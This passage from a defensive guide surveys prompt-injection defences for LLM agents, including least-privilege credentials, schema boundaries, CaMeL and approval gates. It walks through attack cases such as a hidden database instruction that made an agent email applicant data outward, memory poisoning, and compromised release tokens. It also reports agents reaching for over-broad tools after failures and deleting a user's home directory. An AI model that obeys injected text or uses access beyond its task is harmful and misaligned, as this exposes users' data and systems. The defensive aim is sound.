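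In both cases the operator had separated the secrets or the accounts but left a place that one side could write to and the other would read. To find such places, a reviewer can start with the job that has the most access, list everything it loads, including caches, packages, shared folders and saved notes, and check who can write to each. An agent that can write to something a more privileged job loads has, in effect, some of that job's permissions.

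The fixes are fairly simple once someone has found the attack path. A credential meant for downloading packages should not have write access. Cline no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. This makes those jobs slower, but Khan considers the integrity of a release worth a few extra minutes.

### Separate identities

Each remaining fix depends on the one before, so a company should begin by giving each agent its own account and keys. It can't restrict its ticket agent while that agent shares an account with the bug-fixing agent. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

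Separate accounts let the company limit or shut off one agent without affecting the others, but they don't by themselves restrict what each agent can do. Even if Cline had kept separate tokens for its test and production releases, either token could have published both kinds of release. Khan recommended publishing the test releases under another package name, with a token that works only for that package.

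### Tools chosen for each task

Once agents have their own accounts, the deployer can give each run only the tools its task needs. Ordinary code should select those tools before the run reads any untrusted content. For example, a run that summarises a ticket needs a tool that reads tickets but not one that edits customer records, even if the same agent edits records in other runs.

One shortcut is to give the model every tool and tell it to use the least powerful one that will do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models make this choice when nobody is attacking them. The researchers built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three with broader permissions. They used two language models and human reviewers to check that any of the six could complete the task. The simulation also made narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults such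 as connection errors. An agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a task against it if it used a broad tool while a suitable narrow one remained untried.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

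This measure is strict, since a person might also use a tool with broad access after two others had failed. The tools were simulated, and newer models may choose better. But real tools often fail for temporary reasons, and an agent with broad access may respond to a failure by using that access.

Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. General safety training was also unreliable. After it, one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer narrow tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary broad-tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%. Removing the broad tool from the run would have reduced that rate to zero.

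#### Hiding risky tools until they are needed

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested a method that hides risky tools from an agent until its task needs them. Each tool's description states what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. At each step, ordinary code shows the model only the tools that the task needs next, and keeps a risky one hidden until a trusted step has supplied the authorisation. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email sees the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, while an agent asked only to summarise the email never sees it.

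The researchers compared this with a method that also showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk. They ran 240 attacks per method on each of seven models. The models made the call the attacker wanted in 25% of trials under the comparison method and in none when the code hid risky tools. They still completed every task that required a risky tool.

The results are uniform because of how Iyer and Babu built the test. All seven models scored exactly 25% because a quarter of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the comparison method exposed. The zero follows almost necessarily from the design, since a model can't call a tool that the surrounding program won't run. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how often they would hold in a real company.

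The most important assumption is that outside text can't supply the authorisation. Iyer and Babu also ran the attacks on a simulated worst-case agent that obeys every injection it can. When the attacker could forge the authorisation, the success rate against this agent rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the protection. The trusted step also has to be meaningful. In their benchmark, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, which on its own would protect very little in a real mailbox.

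### Credentials tied to the requester and the task

The tools granted to a run determine which functions it can call, but the credential each function uses determines whose data the run can reach. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It is safer to issue a credential limited to that person's meetings when the run starts and have it expire when the run ends.

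An agent should get only the permissions its task needs, and never more than the requester has. In the ServiceNow case, the requester was an administrator, so a credential with all of the requester's rights would have allowed everything that went wrong. Categorising one ticket requires only reading that ticket and perhaps changing its category. A credential limited to those actions on that ticket would not have let the agent open the restricted ticket.

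Strangers can start some agent jobs. For example, anyone who filed an issue with Cline started a triage run, so that run should have had about as much access as a member of the public.

Cline's experience also supports using credentials that expire quickly. Its staff believed they had revoked the npm token because npm's management page showed no active ones, but that page didn't list the exposed token, which still worked eight days later. A token that expired after each release would have been useless by then, even if nobody had revoked it. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through a system that verifies the GitHub job making the release. This change would not make a shared cache safe, because an attacker who controls the release job can still publish while it is running.

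### Authorisation at each call

Even within a short run, an early decision about permissions can become out of date. The six agencies therefore recommend a central service that decides on each action when the agent requests it. The service needs to compare each request with something more precise than a list of permitted tools. If a user has asked for a payment, a list that allows the payment tool will also allow a payment to an attacker's account.

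In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested a system that checks both a tool's name and the values passed to it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and a message from someone else gives a different account number. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. The payment entry requires the account number to come from the bill and allows only one payment. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list, so it refuses a payment to the other account or a second payment to the right one. If the agent needs a step that the list left out, another model reviews the request and can add it.

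On AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary user tasks with injected instructions, ToolFence reduced the share of successful attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 0%. Without an attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks, compared with 66.3% when it had no defence. Much of the protection came from the checks on values. On another benchmark, with the model Llama3.3-70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 24.0% without those checks.

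A further test used 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only which tool was called stopped 31 of them. Adding rules about where values came from, the stage of the task and the number of uses stopped all but five. Li and colleagues had designed many of the calls to break these extra rules, so the proportions don't predict what a deployer would see. The remaining five all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A system that takes the user's request as its authority can't detect that someone has deceived the user.

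Long tasks were much harder to protect. In a benchmark where the attacker spreads false information across many records, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful action look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it. The company could remove that reviewer, but the agent could then use only what was on the original list.

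### The cost in work and lost function

When Li and colleagues removed the reviewer in the Llama3.3-70B test, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence. The original list had left out steps that legitimate tasks needed. A deployer who writes permissions in advance should expect similar omissions and decide who can add permissions.

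Checking calls also takes time. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. CaMeL, an earlier and stricter design that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, took 12.95 times as long. CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack on Qwen3-max, but the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks.

Someone also has to describe each tool, including its risk. For the roughly 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's benchmark, two people independently rated the risk of each and used the higher rating when they disagreed. A company would have to revise its ratings whenever a tool changed. When the researchers set the penalty for risky tools too low, their system blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool, because it kept choosing a risky shortcut that it then did not authorise.

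Dividing ServiceNow's agents into teams would remove some of the cooperation the feature was built to provide. An administrator who wanted agents in different teams to work together would have to connect them deliberately. This is extra work, but it makes somebody decide whether the connection is worth the risk.

To limit these drawbacks, the six agencies suggest starting with low-risk tasks and little access, then expanding both as the company learns how the agent behaves. Cline removed its triage agent entirely, although Khan had suggested keeping it and restricting it to reading files and running the few GitHub commands that triage requires. Sorting issues doesn't need a shell, so Cline could have kept most of the agent's benefit under those restrictions.

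## Checking tool output before it reaches a privileged step

When a company splits bug fixing into a reading run and a coding run, the diagnosis passed from the first to the second can contain an attacker's text, even if the runs have separate credentials. The usual mistake is to trust text because a model has already read and rewritten it.

### How raw output gets through

The most direct route for an attacker's text is through the deployer's own instructions. Developers often write these as a template with gaps, such as one for the customer's name, which a program fills from a web form. Whatever a stranger types into the name field then becomes part of the system prompt, or of what OpenAI calls the developer message. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns against this because developer messages take precedence over user messages, so text placed there gives an attacker the most control.

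OpenAI recommends putting untrusted text in user messages instead. This change is easy and gives the text less authority, but the model still reads it. Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest that a well-written injection in a user message could still work.

Free text can also pass from one agent to another. A reading agent answers in prose, a program inserts the answer into a request to an acting agent, and the acting agent treats the whole request as its user's instructions.

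If an agent saves notes on what it reads, a later run may load them long after anyone remembers the original page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The survey also cites MINJA, an attack that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending the agent queries. That figure measures how often the false entries got into memory, not any harm they later caused. A program that stores notes should store each note's source with it, so that a later run can treat text from untrusted sources as untrusted.

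### Why a summary is no safer than its source

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent delegated parts of the user's request to a database agent and to a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

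The database agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent had a separate model summarise them. So far the hidden instruction had not changed any agent's actions. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The notification agent messaged Julie, but it also emailed the details to the outside address.

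All three agents ran CaMeL, a defence that hides untrusted text from the model that plans an agent's actions. It worked within each agent, but the notification agent could not detect that part of the request had come from a stranger.

A model that summarizes text also reads any injection in it, so the injection can affect the summary. Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that the output could contain the original attack or a modified version of it. A summary can also hide where its contents came from, as when Sentry's AI, Seer, presented an attacker's fix as its own conclusion.

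This kind of failure was rare in a larger test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, with 949 attack attempts on each of five models. With CaMeL protecting each agent separately, 0.5% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1, 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on the other three. Every successful attack got through in text that one agent passed to another.

### Building a schema boundary

OpenAI advises developers to pass structured fields between steps so that attackers have no free text in which to hide instructions. It says that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk "but *don't fully remove*" it.

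OpenAI's examples include fixed schemas and required field names, but these may not restrict what each field contains. An attacker can still put anything in a required field called "summary", for example, so the deployer also has to limit the values. A schema boundary does this with ordinary code that lets only fields of a fixed type and permitted value pass from one step to the next.

Suppose the software company wants an agent to send each support ticket to the right team. One model reads the ticket, and a separate step with access to customer records assigns it. The company could build the boundary between them as follows:

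1. Choose the decision that the next step has to make. To assign a ticket, the company needs to know which team should handle it and how soon. It doesn't need the customer's account of what happened, so that stays on the reading side.
2. Define the permitted values. The category can be billing, delivery, fault, account or other, and the priority can be low, normal, high or urgent. If the next step also needs to find an order, the reader can pass an order number, which is an identifier for a record the company already holds.
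3. Reject everything else. The code refuses a misspelt category, an extra field or an explanation after the priority, and sends the ticket to a person. It must not quote the rejected text in an error message to the acting model, because that would deliver the text anyway.
4. Check each value against trusted records. The code confirms that the order exists and belongs to the customer who is logged in. It takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the ticket.

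Many model providers let developers force a model's reply to fit a schema. This makes rejections less common, but it doesn't check who owns an order, so the company still needs its own code for that.

#### How much an attacker can say

With five categories and four priorities, the reader can send only 5 × 4 = 20 different messages. That is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages.

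Suppose a developer adds a 500-character notes field. With 95 printable ASCII characters to choose from, each position can hold up to log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits, so the field can hold up to about 3,285 bits. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but an attacker needs only one that works as an instruction.

The final check matters because an unchecked eight-digit order number has 100 million possible values, which adds about 26.6 bits to the message. If the customer has three orders, the check allows only those three numbers or "none", so the whole message has 80 possible forms, or about 6.3 bits.

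Numbers and lists need limits too. An integer with no maximum could carry as much information as the notes field if it ran to nearly 1,000 digits. About 760 ticket messages in a single run could together carry the same amount. A model would have to decode the hidden text before following it, which makes such an attack much harder, but setting a maximum length takes almost no effort.

Bits measure how much an attacker can communicate, not how much damage the message can do. A yes-or-no field for whether to issue a refund carries only one bit, but a false "yes" costs the company money.

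#### Schemas for three agents

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built and tested this kind of boundary. They let a reading model pass only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. They applied it to three agents:

| Agent | What the reading model passes on | How the agent uses it |
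|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review: how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is | Sees the median scores and the number of reviews |
| Meeting scheduling | Suggested times, chosen from a fixed set of slots | Compares them with the user's calendar |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious code regions | Opens those regions and writes a fix |

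The median limits the influence of any one review. If one of a product's nine reviews is hostile, it can shift the median only to a neighbouring score, however extreme its own score is.

The bug-fixing schema identifies each file by its position in a numbered list that the program made before the run, so the reading model can refer to a file without writing its name. The model also gives the first and last line of each region and chooses the region's role from a fixed list.

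These fields contain the bug's possible location but not what went wrong. A planning model therefore explores a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans. Another model, which can read the bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The coding agent gets that plan and the fields but never sees the report.

The company could use this design to fix bugs described in public error reports. An attacker could still direct the coding agent to working code, such as the lines that check passwords, and the agent might damage that code while trying to fix a bug that doesn't exist. But the attacker couldn't tell the agent what to write there.

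Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero for all three agents, as expected, because the attacker's words never reach the acting model. Their tests are less informative about how much the boundary reduces task performance. The shopping agent completed only 21.8% of its tasks even without a defence, so its performance had little room to fall.

### What a schema cannot stop

#### Permitted but false values

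A customer can word a ticket so that the reading model wrongly marks it urgent. "Urgent" is a permitted value, so the code accepts it. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from the attacks they try to prevent, because the agent is still doing its assigned task, but with bad information.

The code can catch some false values by checking them against trusted records. It can compare a claimed purchase with the order database, but no database records whether a problem is really urgent. The company has to limit what values it can't check are able to trigger. A ticket falsely marked urgent wastes a little staff time if it only moves up a queue, but it could get an attacker money if urgent tickets qualify for automatic refunds.

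#### A free-text field left in for convenience

Staff will often want a notes field, because a category and a priority don't tell them much. The company can add one without exposing the acting model to the note's text. Code stores the note under a label and passes only the label to the acting model, and the program shows the note to a person. Jacob and colleagues handle the meeting description this way in the scheduling agent, so it goes into the calendar without the acting model reading it.

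This works until another model reads the note in the calendar entry. If the company later adds an agent that prepares staff for the next day's meetings, that agent will read the note, and its developers may assume that calendar entries are internal text.

#### Tasks that depend on prose

Some requests let outside text determine what the agent does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. No fixed list of values can cover such a task, because the user wants the agent to follow the instructions on the page.

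Ma and colleagues found that these requests were also the easiest to attack. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, 87.5% of attacks succeeded when the outside text determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of requests in which the user named the action. The deployer can narrow the task, for example by letting the agent create calendar entries from the list but not send payments. Otherwise a person has to decide which items the agent should carry out.

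### Six designs for separating reading from acting

A schema boundary is one way to keep untrusted content from controlling an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six broader designs. They share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

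| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Mislead the model's choice, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Get its own document misclassified |
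| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Change the quarantined model's answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends outside text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has turned the prompt into a query | Influence that query |

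The map-reduce design suits the recruiter's agent that screens CVs. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and code then ranks the candidates. A hidden line in one CV could still inflate that candidate's experience, just as a visible lie could, but it couldn't make the agent reject everyone else.

Coding agents are harder to restrict because they need to learn about software that strangers wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. But a 30-character name made from letters, digits and underscores can carry up to about 179 bits, which is enough for a short command.

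The paper proposes these designs and discusses their usefulness and security, but doesn't measure either. It recommends combining the designs, since no single one is likely to cover every case. It also argues that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so it recommends building agents for particular jobs.

#### The quarantined and the privileged model

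Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. If a user requests a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends a command to fetch it to ordinary software called the controller. The controller stores the email under a label such as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1, and the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

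Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass on only one kind of output, a choice from a fixed set of categories, once code has checked that the choice is in the set. Jacob and colleagues later extended this small schema boundary to numbers and combinations of fields.

Labels keep an attacker from giving the privileged model orders, but the contents behind them can still do harm. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, which the controller stores under a label. If someone has tampered with the notes, the address could be the attacker's. In that case, the privileged model uses the correct tool and document but sends the document to the attacker.

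### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. In Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the example is a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

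1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and marks it as coming from an outside source.
3. The program asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address. Because the answer was derived from the email, the interpreter marks the address as untrusted too.
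4. The program tries to send the reminder. Before allowing this, the interpreter checks the recipient against a security policy. It can send the reminder without asking if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise ask the user.

CaMeL calls these marks capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything computed from that value. The interpreter can therefore distinguish an address the user typed from an identical one the model found in an email.

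The privileged model finishes writing its program before any tool returns data, so an email can't add a step, but it can still influence which planned steps run. If the program notifies the finance team when an email contains an invoice, a stranger can trigger the notification by sending an invoice.

The tracking also has a gap, identified in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an invoice. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no" and the interpreter may still mark it as trusted, even though the email's author determined the result.

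Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a policy that often requires approval may lead users to give it without looking. Willison welcomed the design but was nervous about depending on users to think through security policies.

#### Carrying the marks between agents

In the job-applicant attack, the marks were lost when the coordinating agent put the summary into a written request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't see.

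The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, so a developer can't accidentally mix tool output into instructions. The data stays marked when it reaches the other agent. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against this version. This version works for systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others below it. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need a further design.

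### What the protection costs

CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Tests in 2026 support this as far as security goes, but they also found a heavy cost. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defences, including a new one called SARA, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table shows its results:

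| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks: none / CaMeL / SARA | Ordinary tasks completed: none / CaMeL / SARA |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 0.11% / 0.06% | 72.5% / 40.9% / 66.7% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% / 0.28% / 0.62% | 87.7% / 71.7% / 81.2% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% / 0.12% / 0.17% | 65.0% / 25.3% / 56.0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9% / 0.21% / 0.63% | 79.0% / 49.4% / 67.1% |

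CaMeL lowered the agent's task completion rate by 16 to 40 percentage points. SARA lowered it by 6 to 12 points and stopped almost as many attacks.

SARA lets the agent read outside text normally, but checks what the agent does with it. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to get the file's identifier from a search result, so SARA lets it use that value. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, SARA records that the second recipient came from outside text and refuses the call unless the user's request separately supports that recipient. The address doesn't become acceptable if it appears again in a later search result.

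This is more flexible than a fixed program, but SARA uses language models to judge what the user authorised, so it can't offer a firm guarantee. It also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. The attacks in the table used four fixed wordings, and an attacker who studied SARA might succeed more often.

In tougher tests, Ma and colleagues repeatedly revised their attacks against ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall. It also lost the most function on four of the five models tested. They attribute its resistance to how it tracks information, which rewording an attack doesn't change, but this depends on someone having written the policies correctly.

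#### Why the cost varies so much

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that the loss depended heavily on the model. It averaged 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels for instructions and data increased the loss for those two by another 0.85 points. Better models probably write better programs, which would explain their smaller losses.

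CaMeL's results also depend on the setup. A normal agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it. CaMeL's planning model has to write code for that output before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Neither benchmark Peters-Gill and colleagues used supplied these descriptions, and they had to add them before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Differences in this preparation may explain some of the gap between published results. On AgentDojo alone, CaMeL's completion rate ranges from 30% in *SecureClaw* to 72% in the table.

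### The case against strict separation

A fixed plan fails when the agent learns something that calls for a new step. This caused most of the CaMeL agents' task failures in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The other agent's program didn't check for this, so it continued with the wrong data. No attacker was involved, but the defence made an ordinary mistake harder to notice.

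Garby and colleagues argue that such rigidity is unnecessary. In their approach, a program can start, copy or clear separate conversations with a model while it runs, and the system tracks which information has influenced each one. They proved that their rules keep untrusted information from affecting protected results, and had a computer check the proofs. The theorem covers every program written in their language, including agents that generate and run code. This is strong evidence that security doesn't require a fixed plan, but it doesn't establish how many everyday tasks such an agent would complete.

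Protecting the privileged model also takes extra engineering work. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent needed a reader, a planner, a judge and a coding agent to do what one agent normally does. Willison called the dual LLM design "pretty bad" because it adds complexity and makes the experience worse for users. The complexity also creates security risks, since one new feature that passes raw text to the privileged model can undo the protection.

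The most serious objection is that strong models may no longer need this much protection. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their 949 attacks without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore have reduced what the agent could do, with no measurable benefit.

Those attacks came from a known benchmark and did not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against taking the zero to mean the model is immune, and cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses, but one realistic email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.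 OpenAI still recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage.

An attack success rate of 1.5% may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to edit. For an agent that can make payments, it would mean about three successful attacks in every 200 attempts. A company can also use a schema boundary without adopting CaMeL or giving up many tasks. The step that assigns tickets doesn't need the customer's prose, so it works almost as well with only a category and a priority. Strict separation will limit a general assistant much more, because the requests it handles can't be reduced to a short list of decisions.

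## Choosing which actions to block, limit or send for approval

Even with a schema boundary in place, a false "urgent" value can trigger a refund. The deployer therefore has to decide which of the agent's actions ordinary code will block, which it will limit and which will need a person's approval. A common mistake is to require approval for every action, which often leads to the opposite mistake of removing the checks altogether.

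### Asking a person about everything

In its developer guide for Agent Builder, OpenAI says to keep approvals on for MCP tools so that users confirm every operation, including reads. Agent Builder was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The advice makes some sense for a developer who can't tell in advance which calls will matter, but it only works if users read the requests.

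According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The rejections of plans show that users do reject some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

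Anthropic also paid a research vendor to run a study with 1,053 testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

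The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline, known as approval fatigue, explains only some of the missed commands, because the testers missed about five in six even early on. They also stopped only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and missed 110.

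Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm their own work. Developers may be more careful with their own files, and 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would catch an attack. The gap is wide enough that auto mode would probably still do better.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline among people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The effort they put into comments suggested that habit explained the change better than justified trust did.

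People seem to do better with a few requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because unwanted actions were common in Yan's test and some were fairly harmless.

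Even a careful person can't judge an approval request that leaves out important information. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks to build a software project, and the prompt shows an ordinary build command. A malicious component in the project could read the developer's keys during the build, but the prompt wouldn't show this.

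### Removing every stop

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff had also let any Python program run without asking, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

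Some users gradually remove approval steps by choosing "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

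An agent with no checks on its actions can do serious damage even if nobody attacks it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is the shell's shorthand for that directory. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data or other irreversible harm. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share across all mistakes is probably lower.

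### Sorting actions before the agent runs

A deployer can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance how to treat each kind of action. The decision depends on whether someone can undo the action, how much it can affect and whether it sends data out.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of reversibility and a gate that, by default, sends only actions in the three hardest-to-undo classes for approval. The class depends on the deployment as well as the tool. Deleting a customer record is reversible if the company has a recent backup and knows how to restore it, but permanent otherwise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes, ranging from reading data to creating other agents. It treats drafts for a person as fully reversible and payments as irreversible.

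Reversibility isn't enough on its own. A company can restore its DNS settings in minutes, but an attacker may already have received some of its email. The software company from the earlier sections might sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What can it affect? | Does anything leave? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a ticket's category | Yes | One ticket | No | Run without asking |
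| Edit the sender's own customer record | Yes, if the system keeps old values | One customer | No | Run, with an hourly limit |
| Refund an order | Rarely | One order | Money | Run up to a limit, then ask |
| Publish a software release | No, once customers install it | Every customer | Code | Ask |
| Delete customer records in bulk | Only from a backup | Every customer | No | Block |
| Send customer data to a new outside address | No | Anyone in the data | Data | Block |

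The company should start with blocks, since they don't need anyone's attention. If no job needs bulk deletion, the simplest block is to leave the bulk-deletion tool out of the tool grant. Otherwise, ordinary code can refuse the call.

Limits enforced in code allow useful actions while reducing the damage an agent can do. They should cover the total as well as each action. If the agent can refund up to $50 per ticket, an attacker who files 200 tickets could collect $10,000. A limit of $500 a day across all tickets would hold the daily loss to $500, even if the attacker deceived the model. However, on a busy day some genuine customers will have to wait for a person to approve their refunds.

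The few remaining actions can go to someone who has time to read them. Each request should state in plain language what will change, who will receive anything that is sent and whether the company can undo the action. Ordinary code should take these details from the tool call, because a model that an attacker has fooled might describe the action misleadingly. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people reject either a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may try another.

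The deployer has to make these decisions firmly. In Yan's study, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action. Yan added some participants to the standing-rule group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

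#### Making more actions reversible

A company can require fewer approvals if it makes actions easier to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

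The user still has to review the changes at the end, and may approve them carelessly. Staging also can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS separately controls access to sensitive files.

### Using a model to check actions

Claude Code's auto mode reduces how often developers are interrupted to approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. A separate model checks most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool output or the agent's explanations. This keeps text injected into tool output away from the checking model and prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action.

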